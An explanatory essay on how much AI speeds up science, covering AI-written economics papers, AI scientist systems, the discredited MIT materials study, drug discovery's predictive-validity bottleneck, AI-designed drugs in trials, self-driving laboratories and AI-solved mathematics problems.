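Li (2026) argues in *The Ideation Bottleneck* that the main weakness of AI-written economics papers is their ideas. Li compared 912 papers produced entirely by AI with 41 human papers from two leading journals. The human papers were better on both ideas and execution, and Li attributes 71% of the gap to ideas. Only seven of the AI papers beat the typical human paper on both.

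The 71% compares how far apart the two groups are on ideas and on execution. Li measured each gap in standard deviations, a unit based on how much scores vary from paper to paper. The gap was 2.23 for ideas and 0.90 for execution, and 2.23 is 71% of their sum. That doesn't show how much ideas or execution contribute to a paper's quality. In a tournament where an AI judge compared whole papers, execution scores predicted a paper's rank better than idea scores did.

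AI models did all the grading. Those that scored the ideas were trained on past publication decisions, mostly in management research, to recognise work that would suit a top journal. The human papers had all been published in leading journals, while the AI papers had not been filtered this way, so much of the gap could reflect what editors select. Li's finding that the AI papers varied less in method is easier to trust. About 74% of them compared places that adopted a policy with places that did not, before and after the change, while only 24% of the human papers used this method.

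### What AI scientist systems have found

An AI scientist system is software that chains AI models together to propose hypotheses, plan or run tests and report the results. The Tokyo company Sakana AI released one of the first, The AI Scientist, in 2024. It does machine learning research, so it can run its own experiments on a computer. Sakana put the cost at about $15 a paper. In 2025 Sakana submitted three papers written by a later version to a workshop at a leading AI conference, with the organisers' consent. One scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. *Nature* published a paper on the system in 2026.

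That was a real test by outside reviewers, but an easy one, because workshops accept a much larger share of papers than the conferences that host them, and Sakana's staff had picked the three submissions. Joeran Beel, Min-Yen Kan and Moritz Baumgart tested the original version of the system in 2025. Coding errors ruined five of its 12 experiments, and it presented well-known techniques as new. The system also includes an AI reviewer to judge its papers. When Si and colleagues gave that reviewer the proposals from their 2024 study, its judgments matched the experts' 43% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

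In biology, the systems depend on people to do the experiments. Google's co-scientist, also described in *Nature* in 2026, uses several AI agents to propose, criticise and rank hypotheses. Gary Peltz, a Stanford researcher, tested three kinds of drug that it had suggested for liver scarring and two drugs that Peltz had chosen. Two of the three AI suggestions worked in lab-grown human liver tissue, and neither of Peltz's did. That is encouraging, but with five drugs it could easily be luck.

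José Penadés of Imperial College London asked co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria. Its top hypothesis matched an answer that Penadés's team had spent years establishing but had not yet published. However, the team had published a key part of the answer in 2023, where co-scientist could find it.

Robin, from the San Francisco non-profit FutureHouse, did more of the work. It proposed a treatment strategy for dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, and suggested drugs to test. People ran the experiments, then Robin analysed the results and proposed the next round. It settled on ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma. The evidence, published in *Nature* in 2026, comes from retinal cells in a dish, and no patient has yet shown a benefit.

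Si and colleagues objected in 2025 that the co-scientist and Robin teams had each tested only one or two ideas. That is too few to estimate a hit rate or tell whether the systems choose better than a specialist would. Bisht and colleagues add that in work like Robin's, people still picked the problem, supplied the data and decided what would count as success.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it had set up its own biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) presents the first result, which Claude reached with only "high-level direction" from the company's scientists. About 950 AI agents searched a huge collection of DNA sequences. After 21 hours, they had found a pattern of repeats next to an enzyme that biologists already knew, according to MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* (2026). Some biologists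 complained that Anthropic had overstated the finding and that it partly overlapped with earlier research. One wrote that spotting odd genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the head of the drug company Eli Lilly agreed.

*Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reports that Anthropic does not know what the new enzyme system does. The comparison with CRISPR is fair in one respect, because CRISPR also began as a strange pattern of repeats. Claude has made it faster to notice such patterns, which usefully narrows down what biologists should look at. But Amodei's forecast requires AI to shorten the work that comes afterwards, which took 25 years for CRISPR.

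### The materials study that MIT disowned

For a few months, economists seemed to have much better evidence than this. In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper described 1,018 scientists at an unnamed American company that had supposedly given an AI tool for designing materials to its research teams in random order. It claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that the company's product innovation rose by 17%.

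The paper also seemed to confirm that judgment becomes more valuable when prediction gets easier. The best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little. Toner-Rodgers argued that the best could tell which of the AI's suggestions were worth testing, while the others wasted experiments on false leads.

Daron Acemoglu, who had just won a Nobel Prize in economics, and David Autor, another prominent MIT economist, publicly praised the work. *Nature* and the *Wall Street Journal* covered it. In January 2025 a computer scientist raised doubts about it with Acemoglu and Autor, who alerted MIT. After a confidential review, MIT announced in May that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". It asked for the paper to be removed from the preprint server and said that Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university.

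MIT did not publish the review, citing student privacy, so outsiders don't know exactly what it found. But if nobody can say where the data came from, the results can't be corrected, and even their direction isn't evidence. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb's argument about judgment predates the paper and doesn't depend on it, but what looked like the best measurement supporting that argument is no longer usable. Anyone who still cites the 44% as the effect of AI on materials research is citing a number with no known source.

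## Testing ideas in laboratories, clinical trials and proof checkers

Many scientists who use AI now have more ideas than they can test. *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, draws on records of 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and a survey of 637 scientists in the US and UK. Scientists who saved time with AI saved just under seven hours a week on average and put most of it back into research. But 41% of those surveyed had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, and 44% said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years towards later stages such as experiments and data collection.

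Checking AI's output takes up some of the time it saves. Mihai Codreanu, one of the lead authors, told Hall in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of it on checking. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three quarters. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that health and life scientists spend the largest share on checking. In their fields, checking a prediction can mean running the experiment, so some of their checking time is part of the experimental bottleneck.

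The survey is good evidence of how scientists experience AI, but weak evidence of how much faster science is going. Codreanu and colleagues recruited through online panels, which may attract frequent AI users. People also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, 16 experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer. Today's tools are much better, but people's sense of their own speed is still a poor measure. The survey also can't show that AI caused the backlogs, since they can grow for other reasons, such as a laboratory losing funding.

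Google has an obvious interest in the seven-hour figure. It can also benefit from reporting a backlog of untested ideas, which makes AI look good if readers assume that the ideas are good. Codreanu told Gamble that the team had not looked at their quality, though he suspects that many are worth considering. If most are poor, the problem is how to sort them, and building more laboratories to test them would be wasteful.

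OpenAI's records suggest a similar division of labour. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists who use ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's research messages. In the accompanying survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because research tasks would get done faster. They had all signed up for an OpenAI plan for researchers, so their optimism is less informative than how they used ChatGPT.

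### Why cheaper screening did not bring more drugs

Drug development shows what can happen when the early steps of research improve greatly and the late ones don't. A company chooses a target, usually a protein that it thinks drives a disease, and screens or designs molecules that act on it. Those that do well in cells and animals are then tested in people. Phase 1 trials mainly test safety and dose in a small group, Phase 2 trials test for signs that the drug works in patients, and Phase 3 trials are meant to confirm this in many more. According to *Is machine learning taking over drug discovery?*, clinical development typically takes six to ten years, and fewer than 10% of drugs get through it.

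Between 1950 and 2010, the early steps of drug discovery became much cheaper. Chemists learned to make hundreds of times as many molecules a year, and DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster. Yet the number of new drugs that US regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research halved about every nine years, a hundredfold fall over the period. Jack Scannell, a former neuroscientist and investment analyst, named this trend Eroom's Law (Moore's Law with "Moore" spelled backwards). Scannell told Lubroth in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell* that the number has stayed roughly flat since 2010.

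Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, offer an explanation based on predictive validity, meaning how well the result of a cheap early test predicts the outcome that matters, such as benefit to patients. They measure it as a correlation. At 0 the test is useless, and at 1 it ranks candidates exactly as trials in people would. Suppose 1% of candidates would work in patients, and a company takes forward only those that score best in a laboratory test. Scannell and Bosley's formula then gives these success rates:

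| Predictive validity | Taking the top 1 in 1,000 | Taking the top 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| 0.2 | 4.6% | 7.2% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 46% |
| 0.6 | 35% | 67% |

With a poor test (validity 0.1), screening 100 times as many molecules raises the success rate only from 2.3% to 3.0%. Switching to a test with a validity of 0.2 doubles the success rate with no extra screening. Most people in the industry would consider a difference of 0.1 too small to notice, and often nobody can measure it. But when validity is already 0.5, screening 100 times as many molecules doubles the success rate, which is more than a 0.1 improvement in the test achieves. Using AI to generate more candidates is therefore most useful for diseases that already have good tests.

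Scannell and Bosley suspect that the drug industry's tests have got worse on average because researchers stop using the good ones. Once a reliable test has led to good drugs for a disease, there is little reason to keep working on that disease, and researchers move on to others such as Alzheimer's, where success in mice is a poor guide to success in patients. This is a hypothesis, since nobody in 1950 recorded how well tests predicted results in patients. Scannell also blames the decline in drug research productivity on stricter regulation, a habit of spending more money on every problem, and the growing stock of cheap older drugs that any new one has to beat.

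Scannell doesn't think AI automatically avoids the problem. He told Lubroth that training it on data from poor biological models just increases "the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He is more enthusiastic about companies that first develop a realistic test, often using human data, and then use AI to run it on a larger scale. He now runs his own biotech company, which he founded because its compounds had worked in several unrelated animal models that were unlikely to all be wrong for the same reason.

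Drugs mostly fail late, either because the company chose the wrong target or because the drug turns out to be toxic. In 2023 the chemist and blogger Derek Lowe wrote that no existing AI system reduced either risk. His remark, quoted in *Machine brains and their discontents*, followed a failed trial and 180 layoffs at BenevolentAI, a British company that had advertised its use of AI. The company's eczema drug had been safe enough but had not relieved patients' symptoms. Across the industry, lack of efficacy causes 40–50% of clinical failures and toxicity about 30%, so an AI that only designs better molecules for a given target does not address the largest cause of failure.

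Suppose a drug candidate costs $20 million to discover and an average of $80 million to take through trials, and one in ten succeeds. Each approved drug then costs $1 billion. If AI made discovery free, the cost per approved drug would fall to $800 million. If AI instead doubled the success rate, the cost per approved drug would fall to $500 million.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models have designed protein binders, which is one of the cheaper steps in this process. Timmerman Report points out that a drug must not only bind to its target but also reach the right tissue in sufficient amounts, without affecting other proteins.

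### How AI-designed drugs are doing in trials

Lowe's objection describes what AI could do in 2023. In principle, AI could also help prevent late failures by choosing better targets. In 2024, Eric Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics linked their target to the disease, and AI is well suited to finding such links in large datasets. It could also predict toxicity before anyone takes the drug, or identify the patients most likely to respond, which would allow smaller trials. If AI did these things well, it would improve decisions in the expensive late stages of drug development.

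AI-discovered drugs have so far done better on safety than on efficacy. Analysts led by Madura Jayatunga of the Boston Consulting Group counted their trial results up to the end of 2023. In Phase 1, 21 of 24 drugs had succeeded, well above the industry average. In Phase 2, where a lack of efficacy usually shows up, four of ten had succeeded, which is about average. Ten drugs are too few to rule out a real improvement in Phase 2, but the results are what one would expect if AI were already good at designing safe molecules but not yet at choosing biological targets.

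The strongest case for AI-chosen targets is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's drug for a disease that scars the lungs. Insilico used AI to pick the target and design the molecule, and had a candidate ready for safety studies after about 18 months. In a Phase 2 trial of 71 patients in China, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20. Each group had fewer than 20 patients, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Insilico chose the molecule in early 2021 and announced these results in November 2024. Even if AI had designed the molecule almost instantly, the project up to the announcement would have been only about a third shorter.

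Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has got further. It came out of a collaboration between Nimbus Therapeutics and Schrödinger, a software company whose methods combine physics simulations with machine learning. Takeda later bought the drug and announced in December 2025 that it had beaten placebo in two Phase 3 trials. But its target was already well known, and a rival drug with the same target was on the market. Zasocitinib is therefore evidence that computers can help design a better molecule for a known target, which Lowe didn't dispute.

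A drug from Recursion, an AI drug company, shows how ending a trial early to save time can give the wrong answer. In patients with a disease of the brain's blood vessels, scans after a year suggested that the drug might be shrinking their lesions. Longer follow-up did not confirm the trend, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

In July 2026, Bilodeau (2026) still wrote in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* that the most closely watched AI drugs "could provide insight" into whether the approach works. Two months later, Primack and Rychlewski (2026) were blunter in their headline, *AI is not yet driving drug development*. Drug companies are nevertheless spending heavily on AI. Bristol Myers Squibb has announced plans for what it calls the most powerful AI factory in the life sciences (*Evolving Drug Discovery*, 2026).

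The venture capitalist Bruce Booth, cited in Pearlman (2026), believes in AI for biology but expects an abundance of drug candidates to worsen research productivity in the near term. Pearlman's *The Power of the Gatekeeper* compares Phase 2 trials to a toll booth with one slow lane, where fast cars wait as long as slow ones. The comparison fits if AI's candidates are no better than older ones. If they fail less often, the same number of trials will produce more approved drugs, even if the trials don't get faster. There are still too few Phase 2 results to tell which is happening.

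### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

A self-driving laboratory is meant to speed up testing by having software choose experiments and robots run them. A scientist first sets a goal, such as finding the cheapest recipe for making a protein, and decides which ingredients and settings the software may vary. The software proposes a batch of recipes, and robots mix them and measure the results. The software then fits a statistical model to the results and uses it to choose the next batch. Some of the new recipes are close to the best ones so far, and others are in regions where the model's predictions are very uncertain, in case something better is there. This process repeats until the recipes stop improving or the budget runs out.

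In 2020, chemists at the University of Liverpool had a wheeled robot work on its own in an ordinary laboratory to find a mixture that uses light to make hydrogen from water. It ran 688 experiments in eight days and found mixtures six times as active as those it had started with. The task suited a robot because each experiment was short and produced a single number.

The results of the best-known self-driving laboratory, A-Lab, are disputed. In November 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported in *Nature* that A-Lab had made 41 new materials out of 58 attempted in 17 days of continuous work. Software proposed recipes for compounds that other programs had predicted to be stable, robots mixed and heated the powders, and an AI model interpreted X-ray measurements to identify what had formed. Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and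 several colleagues reviewed the data and concluded that A-Lab had not discovered any new materials. They argued that in about two thirds of the claimed successes, it had probably made a known compound in which some atoms were mixed at random instead of ordered as predicted. The Berkeley team conceded that a person could interpret the measurements better, but maintained that A-Lab had shown a machine could make predicted compounds without help.

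A-Lab's robots seem to have worked well. The weak point was the automated test for success, which could not reliably distinguish new materials from known ones. Running the lab faster would only have produced more doubtful discoveries per day. Scannell makes the same complaint about drug screening.

The best documented work of 2026 has stronger evidence because its result is easier to measure. In February, OpenAI and the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5 had designed experiments to find a cheaper way to make protein, which Ginkgo's automated laboratory then ran. They used a cell-free method, in which the contents of broken-open cells make the protein in a liquid. Over six rounds the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost fell from $698 a gram, the best earlier result, to $422. People still had to handle reagents and improve the protocols. The recipe was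 developed for a single protein, whose green glow makes it unusually easy to measure, and it may not cut the cost of other proteins as much.

Leaving out living cells also removed a delay that robots can do little to shorten. Robots work at night and at weekends, lose no time between steps and pass results on immediately, but human cells in a dish often take about a day to divide. If a culture needs five days to give a result and each experiment depends on the one before, a laboratory can do at most 73 rounds a year. It can run a thousand cultures in parallel, which helps when the software can learn from many at once, but adding robots won't increase the number of rounds.

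Animal studies take longer still, and a study of ageing in mice can last two years or more. Testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes at least five years, unless researchers rely on an earlier sign, such as cholesterol. That sign is useful only if it predicts heart attacks, which is again a question of predictive validity. In Benjamin Jones's model, robots can raise the ceiling on research speed by taking over tasks that people do now, but much of the delay in these studies is waiting, which automating tasks doesn't shorten. Amodei's forecast for biology depends on AI finding early signs good enough to replace some of that waiting.

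Most laboratories are also far from automated. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automation works mostly for some chemistry experiments, is much harder with animals, and can be prohibitively expensive. A robot that costs more than the technicians it replaces may still be worth buying for its speed, but most university groups could not afford one.

### Mathematics, where a computer can do the test

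In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts biomedicine, where every test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, with mathematics, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no time or money. Mathematicians can write a proof in a language such as Lean, and a small program then checks, without human judgement, that every step follows from the ones before. A person still has to confirm that the theorem in the file is the intended one, but that usually takes far less work than checking the whole proof.

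Cheap tests make a low hit rate tolerable. If one attempt in 100,000 succeeds and each costs a cent to generate and check, a success costs $1,000. At $20,000 a test, the price used earlier for a molecule, a success would cost $2 billion at the same hit rate. Producing huge numbers of mediocre ideas is therefore sensible in mathematics but ruinously expensive in drug development. Real attempts at hard mathematical problems cost far more than a cent, but each also gives a clear answer that AI developers can use to train the next model.

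In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open math problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 were resolved in six months of 2026, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four. Counterexamples, which can sometimes be found just by searching long enough, made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade.

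In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, including Terence Tao, objected to the race to solve such problems. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, they accept that AI can now solve major problems, but say that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. Mathematicians value famous problems largely because work on them has tended to produce new concepts and methods that are useful elsewhere. Counting solved problems was a fair way to measure progress when people had to invent those concepts and methods to get a proof, but it no longer is when a computer can accept a proof that nobody can follow.

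The results are still true despite this objection, and other mathematicians can build on a theorem without understanding its proof, as engineers often do. But if the aim is understanding, the 32 problems overstate how much faster mathematics is advancing. People still take months or years to read a long proof, work out why it succeeds and teach it to others. AI may shorten that too, by simplifying and explaining proofs, but no proof checker can measure whether anyone has understood the explanation.
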